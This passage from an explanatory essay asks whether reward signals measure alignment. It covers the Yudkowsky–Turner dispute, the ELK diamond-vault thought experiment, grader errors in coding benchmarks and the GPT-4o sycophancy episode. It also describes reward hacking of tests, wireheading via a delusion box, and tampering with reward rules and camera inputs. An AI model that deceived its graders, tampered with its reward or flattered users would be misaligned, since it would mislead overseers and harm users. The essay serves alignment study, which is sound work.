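# Is reward a reliable measure of alignment, and would an AI that truly pursued its reward be safe?

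## Reward, training and the two halves of alignment

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number, called a reward, that represents how well it did. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used this method on programs that play board games, on robots, and on the language models behind today's chat assistants and coding agents. AI alignment is the field that studies how to get such systems to do what their designers intend.

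In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Turner, two researchers who disagree about much else, each found a different problem with the natural hope that reward measures alignment and that a system that truly pursued its reward would be safe. The hope depends on reward going up whenever the system does the right thing. An example of an imaginary robot can explain most of the terms needed to follow their arguments.

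### The training loop

Suppose a company wants a robot that tidies its office by putting trash in a bin (an example adapted from Turner). The robot has a camera, an arm, and a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Viewed as a rule that turns situations into actions, it is the robot's *policy*. The weights are random at the start, so the arm flails.

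Training proceeds in *episodes*, each of which is one bounded run at the task. Somebody drops a can on the floor, the robot has two minutes to put it in the bin, and the run gets its reward at the end. An operator watches the bin on a screen and presses a button if the can goes in. The operator is the *grader*, the general name for whatever issues reward in practice. The *reward function* is the rule, written as a line of code, that assigns 1 to a run if the operator pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The *reward signal* is the 1 or 0 recorded in the training computer's memory.

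The reward function is the rule for assigning reward, and the reward signal is the number the computer records. Engineers often use the two terms interchangeably, usually without harm. But if spilled coffee shorts the button's wiring, the computer records a 1 although nobody pressed anything, so the signal is wrong even though the rule hasn't changed. If the can bounces out of the bin after the operator has looked away, the rule and the wiring have both worked as designed, but the can is still on the floor.

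What remains is the step that turns reward into learning. Turner's argument concentrates on a family of algorithms called *policy gradient* methods, which make the actions the policy happened to take more or less likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. In its plainest form the rule is

change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Suppose the robot is holding a can, and its policy gives a 10 per cent chance of carrying it to the bin and a 90 per cent chance of dropping it. On one run it carries the can, the operator presses the button, and R is 1. With a step size of 0.1 and one weight for each option, the chance of carrying the can next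 time rises to about 11.7 per cent. If R had been 0, the weights would not have changed. After thousands of episodes, the robot carries cans to the bin nearly every time.

In this formula, R multiplies an adjustment. The robot receives R as an input only if the engineers feed it in, so it could complete its training without any sensor reading of its own reward.

Over the long run, the algorithm pushes up the *expected return*, which is the total reward of an episode averaged over all the ways the episode might go. For the trash robot, whose reward is 1 or 0, the expected return is the probability that the computer records a press of the button. Many writers speak instead of a *loss function*, which training pushes down. For this dispute, the two differ by little more than a minus sign, and both sides use both terms.

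A language model goes through the same loop, but its behaviour isn't random at the start, because an earlier phase called pretraining has already taught it to predict enormous quantities of text. An episode may be one answer to one question, or hours of work on a piece of software. The grader is sometimes a person, who typically reads two answers and picks the better one. People are slow and expensive, so engineers use their choices to train a second network, a *reward model*, which predicts what raters would prefer and can grade millions of answers that nobody reads. In the usual design, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers determines the predicted odds. A gap of 1 means that a rater is predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. In programming and mathematics, the grading is often done by automated tests, which check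 whether the code works or the final answer matches the key. Developers also use another language model as the grader and give it a written list of criteria.

### Outer and inner alignment

A company can end up with a bad robot because it rewarded the wrong thing. It can also reward the right thing and get a robot that has learned a different aim. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment, and alignment researchers have used these terms since.

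They define both problems in terms of the base objective, the criterion by which a training process selects among possible systems. In reinforcement learning this is generally the expected return. The *outer alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. The *inner alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the objective that the trained system pursues. The first is called outer because its gap lies between the machine and the people outside it, and the second is called inner because its gap lies within the machine-learning system.

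*Reward Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), introduces outer misalignment with the story of King Midas, who asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold. The genie follows his instructions perfectly, and the king loses his food, his water and his daughter because the wish itself was flawed.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards, so training in these mazes cannot favour one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to a door or, just as competently, to the red objects. The reward function was fine in either case, but after training it no longer affects the agent's behaviour, which depends on what the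 network learned.

The original definition of inner alignment is narrower than common usage. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term only to a trained system that is itself an *optimizer*, meaning that it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap was optimized by its designer to keep water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, and some trained networks may be more like bottle caps. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative on this point. They allowed that if developers could reliably prevent internal optimizers from arising, the inner problem would not need solving and parts of the outer problem might disappear too. Later writers mostly call a system inner-aligned if it pursues the objective it was trained on, however it does so, and this section uses that looser sense.

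In either sense, inner alignment is a relation between a trained system and its training objective, whatever the designers want. A perfectly inner-aligned system pursues the training objective, whether that objective is good or bad. The trash robot shows the possible combinations, if we assume for the example that a company could train directly on trash being in the bin.

| Training objective | What the trained robot pursues | What happens in the office |
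| --- | --- | --- |
| Trash in the bin | Trash in the bin | The floor is clean |
| Trash in the bin | Red things in the bin, since all the training trash was red | The robot ignores a white cup and bins a red scarf |
| Recorded presses of the button | Recorded presses of the button | The floor is clean for as long as tidying is the best way to get a press recorded |
| Recorded presses of the button | Trash in the bin | The floor is clean, whether or not the operator is watching |

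The third robot is fully inner-aligned, but the company may still regret it. The fourth is not inner-aligned, because it does not pursue what its training rewarded, but it is the robot the company wanted. We can't tell from the definitions how likely each row is.

### The dispute

*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with at least the general competence of a human, would kill everyone if developers built it with the methods they had at the time. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. He does not think alignment is impossible in principle, but he claims that nobody is on course to solve it in practice on the first try that matters.

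In item 18, listed under the central difficulties of outer and inner alignment, Yudkowsky denies that an AI's inputs include any reliable *ground truth* about whether an output was aligned. Ground truth here means a measurement that cannot differ from the fact it is meant to measure. He writes that a high reward signal can follow from doing what the operators wanted, but also from deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. He concludes that even if a system ended up perfectly inner-aligned on the signal, "an AGI strongly optimizing on that signal will kill you".

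Yudkowsky does not expect training to produce an AI that pursues reward. In item 16 of the same list, he argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not generally produce a system that keeps pursuing that loss function in new environments. The "even if" in item 18 introduces a hypothetical in which training does produce an AI that pursues reward, and he says that this would not help.

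Turner, whose doctoral work was on the theory of reinforcement learning, published "Reward is not the optimization target" in July 2022. He disputed an assumption he found among alignment researchers and in the standard textbooks, that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get reward. He argued that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argued that reward serves to shape, or "chisel", the way the trained network thinks, and does not express how good outcomes are.

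He made the first claim precise by defining a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The trash robot, given the chance to press the operator's button itself, would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose a pressed button and a dirty floor over a clean floor and no press, whether or not anything in its network represented reward explicitly. Collecting a lot of reward does not make it one, since any well-trained robot does that.

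Both texts were widely read on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. *Voting results for the 2022 review* ranks Yudkowsky's list first and Turner's essay fifth among the forum's posts from that year.

Turner later replied to item 18 itself in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, which began as an appendix to a longer essay against dividing alignment into outer and inner parts. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes that essay. A common strategy is to capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argued that each of these steps introduces either a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

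In his brief answer to item 18, Turner agrees that the reward signal is not ground truth about alignment, and that nobody should want an AI that primarily values its own reward, because such an AI would not value people. But he denies that the point is important. In his view, designers do not need a signal that is safe to maximize, because providing one was never the purpose of reward. The post originally said that he agreed with most of Yudkowsky's list, but he struck that sentence out in 2024.

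Since the two men agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests, it helps to pull apart what is at issue.

Is the reward signal ground truth about whether the system did what its designers wanted? This question is about measurement, so one can ask it about a button, a panel of raters or a suite of software tests without knowing what goes on inside the system being trained.

If we assume that an agent pursues its reward, whether it is safe depends on what it would do once it became powerful. That might depend on what exactly it pursues, since "its reward" could mean the number in the computer's memory, the operator's approval or the rule in the code. A faulty measure would not by itself make the agent unsafe, because a weak agent, or one with few options, might pursue a faulty measure and do little damage.

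Whether training produces such an agent is a question about learning, and ultimately an empirical one. A company might have a flawless reward function and still get the robot that bins red scarves, or it might have a grader that is easy to fool and get a robot that never tries to fool it.

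## The argument that a reward signal is not ground truth

Yudkowsky makes his case against reward as a measurement in items 18, 19 and 20 of his list, which his institute, MIRI, also publishes. All three items mix claims about measurement with claims about what a powerful AI would do. Separated into steps, the argument is:

1. Training adjusts a system according to numbers that a person or program computes from records, such as camera images, ratings or test results. (Items 18 and 19)
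2. Different events can leave the same record, so a high reward can come from fooling or replacing the operators as well as from doing what they want. (Item 18)
3. Nobody knows a function of sensor readings that is high only when the world behind the sensors is safe. (Item 19)
4. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns their ratings faithfully also learns their errors. (Item 20)
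5. A powerful system that optimizes hard for the signal will find cases where the signal is high and the outcome is terrible. (All three items)

Conclusion: an AGI that perfectly pursued its reward signal would kill its operators.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that the operators would die doesn't follow solely from the claims about how records and raters can produce a false score. He also needs a claim about what a powerful agent would do to secure its reward.

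In item 19, Yudkowsky also says there is no known way to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goals point at particular things in the world, such as the trash itself rather than images of trash. He allows that this can happen by accident, and that humans ended up caring at least partly about their surroundings. Turner disputes the importance of this claim, but reward could be a false measure whichever of them is right.

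### Two states with one observation

The core of the argument fits in two lines. Let *s* be the *latent state*, meaning the actual condition of the world. Let O stand for the cameras, raters' screens and everything else that turns the state into a record, and let *r* be the reward function. Then

reward = r(O(s))

Suppose that a good state s₁ and a bad state s₂ leave the same record, so that O(s₁) = O(s₂). Then r(O(s₁)) = r(O(s₂)) for every reward function r, because a function can't give two different values for one input. The policy gradient rule therefore applies the same multiplier to the actions that led to the bad state as to those that led to the good one.

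Real sensors are noisy, but a weaker version of the result still holds. If the two states leave different records in at most 1% of runs, their average rewards differ by at most 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward.

The proof is short because it assumes the difficult part, that such a pair of states exists and that the system can bring about the bad one. If every bad state left some trace in the record, a reward function could in principle detect it. The proof also requires the record to include everything the grader receives. An operator who gets a log of the robot's motor commands as well as the video may have proof that the robot covered the lens but be unable to read it. The weak point is then the operator's understanding, since the information is available.

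### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano led.

The vault has a camera and many actuators, which an AI operates because they are too complicated for the owner. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video would get the best judgment.

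Some sequences keep the thief out, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, describes two worlds. In s₁ the diamond is safe, and in s₂ someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The camera shows the same video in both, so the people who judge the video give both the same score.

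The AI has information that the judges lack, because the predictor must represent the hack in some form to predict that the camera will still show a diamond afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a *reporter*, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computations, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only in cases simple enough for them to follow, so the reporter has to generalize from those cases to ones people can't follow.

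Training might produce a *direct translator*, a reporter that translates the predictor's inferences about the room into human terms, for example by checking which of the places that people distinguish contains the diamond's coordinates. It might instead produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe. After a hack too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

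Because people know the answers to the training questions, the translator and the simulator agree on all of them and get the same loss, so training doesn't favor either one. If people label even one case wrongly, the simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the translator. Yudkowsky makes the same point in item 20, where he says that the account that best predicts human answers also predicts people's systematic errors.

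Better labels don't rule out a reporter that imitates human judgment. Suppose a person operates the vault herself, tries to trick the judges, and then labels the result, since she knows what she did. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, she might exploit number 9 while the judges consider only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the judges then gives wrong answers in training and loses score. But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough person, who checks all hundred, loses no score, and it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more so that they can label a wider range of cases, but Christiano and colleagues reply that teaching people everything the vault's AI has learned might take far more computation than training that AI.

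Christiano and colleagues rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure, so these counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work without predicting that it will fail. They said it was not obvious which reporter training would find, and they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes an approach, still under research, for distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. If any such method worked, a reward could depend on what the AI's predictor represents about the room, and item 19 would no longer be true of the best known methods.

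The simplest remedy is to install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent ones but don't want to rely on them, because sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the idea of an owner who keeps adding cameras to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. In the notation above, an extra sensor can only reduce the number of bad states that look good. That may be enough if the AI is too weak to reach any of the remaining ones. But every sensor is part of the world the AI acts on, and all the readings may pass through a single computer. More sensors can therefore make a reward signal adequate for a particular system, though engineers would have to test whether they do. They don't make the signal safe to maximize regardless of how capable the system is, which is the subject of item 19.

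### Noise, error and influence

A reward signal can be wrong because of random noise, because the grader makes systematic errors, or because the system influences the grader. These errors affect training in quite different ways.

*Random noise* does the least harm. Suppose the trash robot's operator presses the button after 90 per cent of successes and, by mistake, after 20 per cent of failures. Success then earns 0.9 on average and failure earns 0.2, so over many episodes training still favours success. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in a simple model of reinforcement learning, training with a noisy grader still produces the right behaviour as long as the grader accepts correct work more often than incorrect work.

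*Systematic error* doesn't average out. Suppose the operator can't see behind the bin and assumes that any can that disappears there went in. Every can that lands behind the bin then earns a 1. If that spot is easier to hit than the bin, training will favour it, even if nothing in the robot's network represents an operator. The errors in item 20 are systematic. According to research that *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* also cites, systematic acceptance of wrong answers can make training stall or collapse.

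*Influence over the grader* occurs when the system's actions change the grader or the information it receives. The robot might point the camera at a picture of a clean floor. A more capable system might threaten the operator or take over the computer that records the button presses. An inspector could find the blind spot behind the bin before training began, but she couldn't measure in advance how often the operator would be wrong under pressure from the robot, because that error rate depends on what the robot does. Item 18 covers this kind of influence. Theorists have proved limits on what any agent can learn from a corrupted reward.

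### What search does to a mostly accurate signal

If 1 in 1,000 candidate answers fools the grader, and a system draws *n* candidates independently at random, the chance that at least one of them fools the grader is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates tried | Chance of meeting one that fools the grader |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

A candidate that fools the grader does harm only if the system selects it. The system will select it if it outscores the honest candidates, as a flattering answer might with a vain rater. If the grader can only pass or fail an answer, the damage depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 is correct, and that the grader passes every correct candidate but also 1 in 1,000 of the incorrect ones. Among 10,000 candidates, it will pass about one correct answer and ten incorrect ones, so about ten in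 eleven of the answers it passes are wrong, even though it judged 99.9 per cent of the candidates correctly.

More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't change the proportion of passing answers that are correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Stroebl and colleagues that reached the same conclusion on programming tasks. If a system resamples until an answer passes, false acceptances limit its accuracy no matter how much computing power it uses.

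Training makes rewarded wrong answers more frequent, and a system that models its grader can look for them deliberately, so real systems don't draw candidates at random. A system that cares about the task might find such an answer and decline to use it. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If a candidate must pass two graders with independent errors, only 1 in a million fools both, and 1,000 tries would produce one about 0.1 per cent of the time, but the errors of two raters who both like flattery are not independent.

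In formal mathematics, the rate of false acceptance can be close to zero. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Whether the steps prove the statement depends only on the text, and the checker has the whole text, so the observation argument doesn't apply because there is no hidden state behind the record. Errors can still come from a bug in the checker, a fault in the machine that records its result, or a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended.

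Yudkowsky can accept all this, since item 19 concerns things in the environment. In items 29 and 30 he argues that an AGI's outputs take effect through a world that people don't fully understand, and that people couldn't first check any output powerful enough to prevent others from building a dangerous AGI. If he is right, checkable domains are a real exception, but they don't include the cases he worries about most. People might still be able to put a good deal of valuable work into checkable form, though how much is an open question.

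### A reward from users' approval

A chatbot's advice about someone's life can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

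OpenAI's other measurements didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the users' response. The A/B test relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, whether users liked the answers, so it wasn't an independent check and was likely to share the reward's error.

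This is a company's early account of its own mistake. OpenAI didn't publish a controlled comparison or measure how much each change contributed. Still, the mechanism it describes is ordinary systematic error, which doesn't require anyone to tamper with the clicks. They may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time.

The episode also supports the objection to Yudkowsky that people can correct a bad signal later. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Still, even a few days of error could reach many people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

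Yudkowsky answers in items 3 and 10 that developers can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Nobody can teach a system not to kill its operators by letting it kill them and then assigning a low reward. Developers would have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learned carried over to dangerous ones. He adds in item 28 that people can't foresee all the options open to a system smarter than they are. OpenAI could correct the GPT-4o error because its effects were visible and the old model was still available, so that case doesn't contradict him. The owner of the vault, looking at a normal picture from a hacked camera, would have no reason to correct anything.

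### Software tests as graders

Automated software tests seem closer to proof checking than to users' clicks, since they run the program and check what it does. Developers use them both as rewards and in *benchmarks*, sets of problems for measuring models after training. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of these benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 problems, each of which pairs a reported fault in real software with hidden tests that a repaired version must pass. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that the problem never specified, such as a particular function name. In another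 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for its model.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate team of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken. The agents blamed weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4 per cent.

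Neither audit is about training, and the errors they found were mostly *false negatives*, in which a test rejects correct work. Yudkowsky's argument depends on *false positives*, in which the grader accepts bad work, because an agent that pursues reward gains nothing when correct work gets a zero. False negatives still make the signal a poor guide to what the designers wanted, and they can steer training towards irrelevant details.

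In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for both errors in SWE-Gym, a public collection of programming tasks whose tests serve as rewards. Models from two developers examined the tests and wrote alternative fixes that followed the task description. A false negative counted only if the tests rejected one of those fixes. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55 per cent had a test that rejected correct work. In one task, 30 of 40 training attempts did what the bug report asked and received no reward, while the only attempt that was rewarded went beyond the report.

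False positives were common too. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different code changes that passed the tests on audited tasks, and used counterexamples to show that 26.1 per cent of them broke something. AI models made most of these judgments. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposed false positives without seeing the verdicts, one judged that 10 of the code changes were wrong and the other that 12 were.

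To measure the effect on training, they trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs of each. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 percentage points higher on problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The gain came mainly from removing and replacing tasks that rejected correct work. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives didn't detectably change scores. However, the benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong fixes, so the scores could not have shown whether the model was producing fewer of them.

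### Whether a good enough signal suffices

Chuyifei Zhang, who was not part of the SWE-Gym audit, ran an experiment to isolate the effect of weak tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about a hundred per task) and keeping everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main analyses. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 points.

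Yet the weak tests had rewarded plenty of bad code. Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that nearly half were wrong. The rest reflected defects in the tests or could not be confirmed as wrong. The proportion of such rewards didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong answers. This suggests that the model was rewarded for its existing mistakes and had not learned to exploit the tests.

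A flawed reward was good enough, then, for a small model and a short training run, but other experiments turned out worse. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a run in which the developers mixed in problems with weak tests, and the model's accuracy on a separate test set suddenly dropped partway through. When they mixed in problems whose tests might reject correct code, the model's performance plateaued at a lower level.

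Repairing the tests can also cause correct solutions to be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a case where new tests caught a wrong solution but ran so slowly that most correct solutions failed too. Developers can also keep checking while training continues. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days across 147 training environments, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, the developers reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did. This kind of later correction is practical as long as the developers can understand what they reconstruct.

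Whether a signal is good enough also depends on how capable the system is. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write code that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found such code for 22.4 per cent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model given the same instructions, found it for 57.8 per cent on average over three attempts. The tests were the same, so the error rate measured with the weaker model badly underestimated how often the stronger one could pass them without solving the problem.

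Both models had been told to cheat, and they could see some of the tests and part of the correct fix. Wrong answers were much rarer in data from an agent that had only been given tasks. Rajan examined 873 solutions that differed from the reference fix but had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong. Some graders also withstood deliberate attack. Rajan's automated attackers tried 61 tasks from a scientific computing benchmark and passed none of them.

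## What it could mean for an agent to be aligned with its reward

Rajan's models looked for code that would fool the tests because Rajan had told them to. The AI in Yudkowsky's item 18 would need no such instruction, because it is by assumption perfectly inner-aligned on its reward signal. That description could fit several different agents, which would behave differently as soon as the reward stopped matching how well the work was done.

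### Four things an agent might care about

Suppose the company that owns the trash robot writes a new rule. A run now earns one point for every can in the bin when the run ends. The operator counts the cans on her screen and types in the number, and the computer stores it as the reward. A robot trained this way might end up caring about any of these:

- the number in the computer's memory
- the operator's approval, meaning her judgment that the run deserves a high score
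- the verdict of the present rule on what really happens, meaning how many cans are actually in the bin
- the outcome the company had in mind when it wrote the rule, which is a tidy office

On an ordinary day all four robots put cans in the bin and earn the same points. To tell them apart, we can make each robot three offers. The first is a button that sets the stored number to any value. The second is a photograph of a full bin that fits over the camera lens, so that the operator counts cans that aren't there. The third is a chance to tidy after the operator has gone home, when nobody will see the result and the computer will store nothing. Assume that a robot loses nothing by accepting an offer, that nobody finds out, and that no further training follows.

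| What the robot cares about | A button that sets the number | A photograph that deceives the operator | Tidying with no reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stored number | Presses it | Uses it, if there is no button | Has no reason to tidy |
| The operator's approval | Ignores it, since nobody has approved of anything | Uses it, unless it wants approval that would survive the truth | Has no reason to tidy |
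| The present rule's verdict on what really happens | Ignores it | Ignores it | Bins the cans |
| A tidy office | Ignores it | Ignores it | Tidies the floor |

"Has no reason to tidy" means that the robot is indifferent to tidying, so its concern for reward doesn't determine what it will do that evening. How the second robot responds to the photograph depends on what counts as approval. If the robot wants any high score from the operator, deceiving her works as well as pleasing her. If it wants the score she would give with full knowledge, the photograph is useless.

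The last two robots give the same answer, but they would act differently if the office fridge were full of unopened cans of drink. The robot that follows the rule would move them all to the bin, because the rule awards a point per can, whether or not it is trash, while the robot that wants a tidy office would leave them where they are.

### AIXI and the delusion box

Theorists can describe the first kind of agent exactly. *AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is an idealized agent that maximizes reward by definition. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, part of which is a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. These weights give it a probability for each possible next observation.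 It then takes the action with the highest value, where

value of an action = Σ (probability of observation o) × (reward in o + value of the best next action)

The sum covers all possible observations, and the calculation repeats up to some horizon. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* explains that nobody can build AIXI, because it assumes infinite computing power. AIXI is useful here because nobody has to guess what training made it care about. The trash robot doesn't have to receive its reward as an input, but AIXI receives a reward at every step and chooses its actions to raise the total. According to Bill Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hutter himself discussed the possibility that such an agent would corrupt the source of its rewards.

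*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives agents modelled on AIXI a simple way to do this. Every observation from the world passes through an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent writes the program that the box runs.

The reward-maximizing agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be its average reward without using the box. If it uses the box, it expects at least P per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, since it might earn the maximum in a world without a box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward when P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will switch to it by the time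 it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will switch by 91 per cent.

Researchers call this *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains. The rats forgot to eat and sleep. Ring and Orseau's agent would be less helpless than the rats because it only has to overwrite its reward. It would still receive accurate information about everything else and could reason about it.

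An agent with a goal in place of a reward can also end up using the box. Ring and Orseau describe one whose goal is defined as a test on its observations. It programs the box to produce observations that pass the test whenever that is quicker than achieving the goal without the box. An agent that wants to predict its observations uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four agents they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because the box's output can't teach it anything about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argued for these results and proved them only where they could. The point about goals needs little proof, though, because a robot that wants its camera to show cans in the bin will accept the photograph even if it has never cared about points.

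### Tampering with the rule and with its inputs

The button and the photograph are examples of two kinds of *reward tampering*, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses separately. An agent tampers with the reward function when it inappropriately influences the rule that computes its reward, or that rule's output. It tampers with the inputs when it inappropriately influences the information that the rule receives. The paper illustrates both with an agent that moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designers want diamonds.

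In the first grid, one setting determines whether a rock earns +1 or −1 point, and another does the same for a diamond. The agent flips a setting by stepping on its floor tile. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks, but visiting a user on another tile corrects them. Rather than seek this correction, an agent that maximizes the reward it will receive sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

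In the second grid, nobody can change the reward rule. It counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent sees four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view of them. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

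An agent that cares about the stored number has a motive for both kinds of tampering. An agent that judges the future by its current rule gains nothing from a more generous rule later, and some proposals for safer agents rely on this. But if it applies the current rule to what it expects to see, it will still tape fake diamonds to its lens. It has no motive for either kind of tampering only if it applies the current rule to the squares themselves. Even then it may do the wrong thing because the rule itself can be wrong, as at the start of the first grid, where it rewards rocks.

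Whether something counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. The trash robot changes what the operator sees whenever it turns its head, and nobody minds, but covering the lens with a photograph changes her view in a way the company never meant to allow. Emptying the fridge into the bin isn't tampering, because the rule and its inputs work as designed and the fault is in the rule itself.

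The robot's motive to tamper also depends on whether it shares a camera with the operator. If the robot steers by the same camera that the operator watches, covering it with the photograph also blinds the robot, which may need to see. If the operator has a separate camera, the robot loses nothing by covering that one. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of such arrangements to find out which motives are possible. The diagrams can rule out a motive to tamper, but they can't show that an agent has one.

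### How an agent could care about more than its observations

The third and fourth robots have goals concerning real cans and real floors, although they only ever receive camera images. Two early proposals suggest how that might work.

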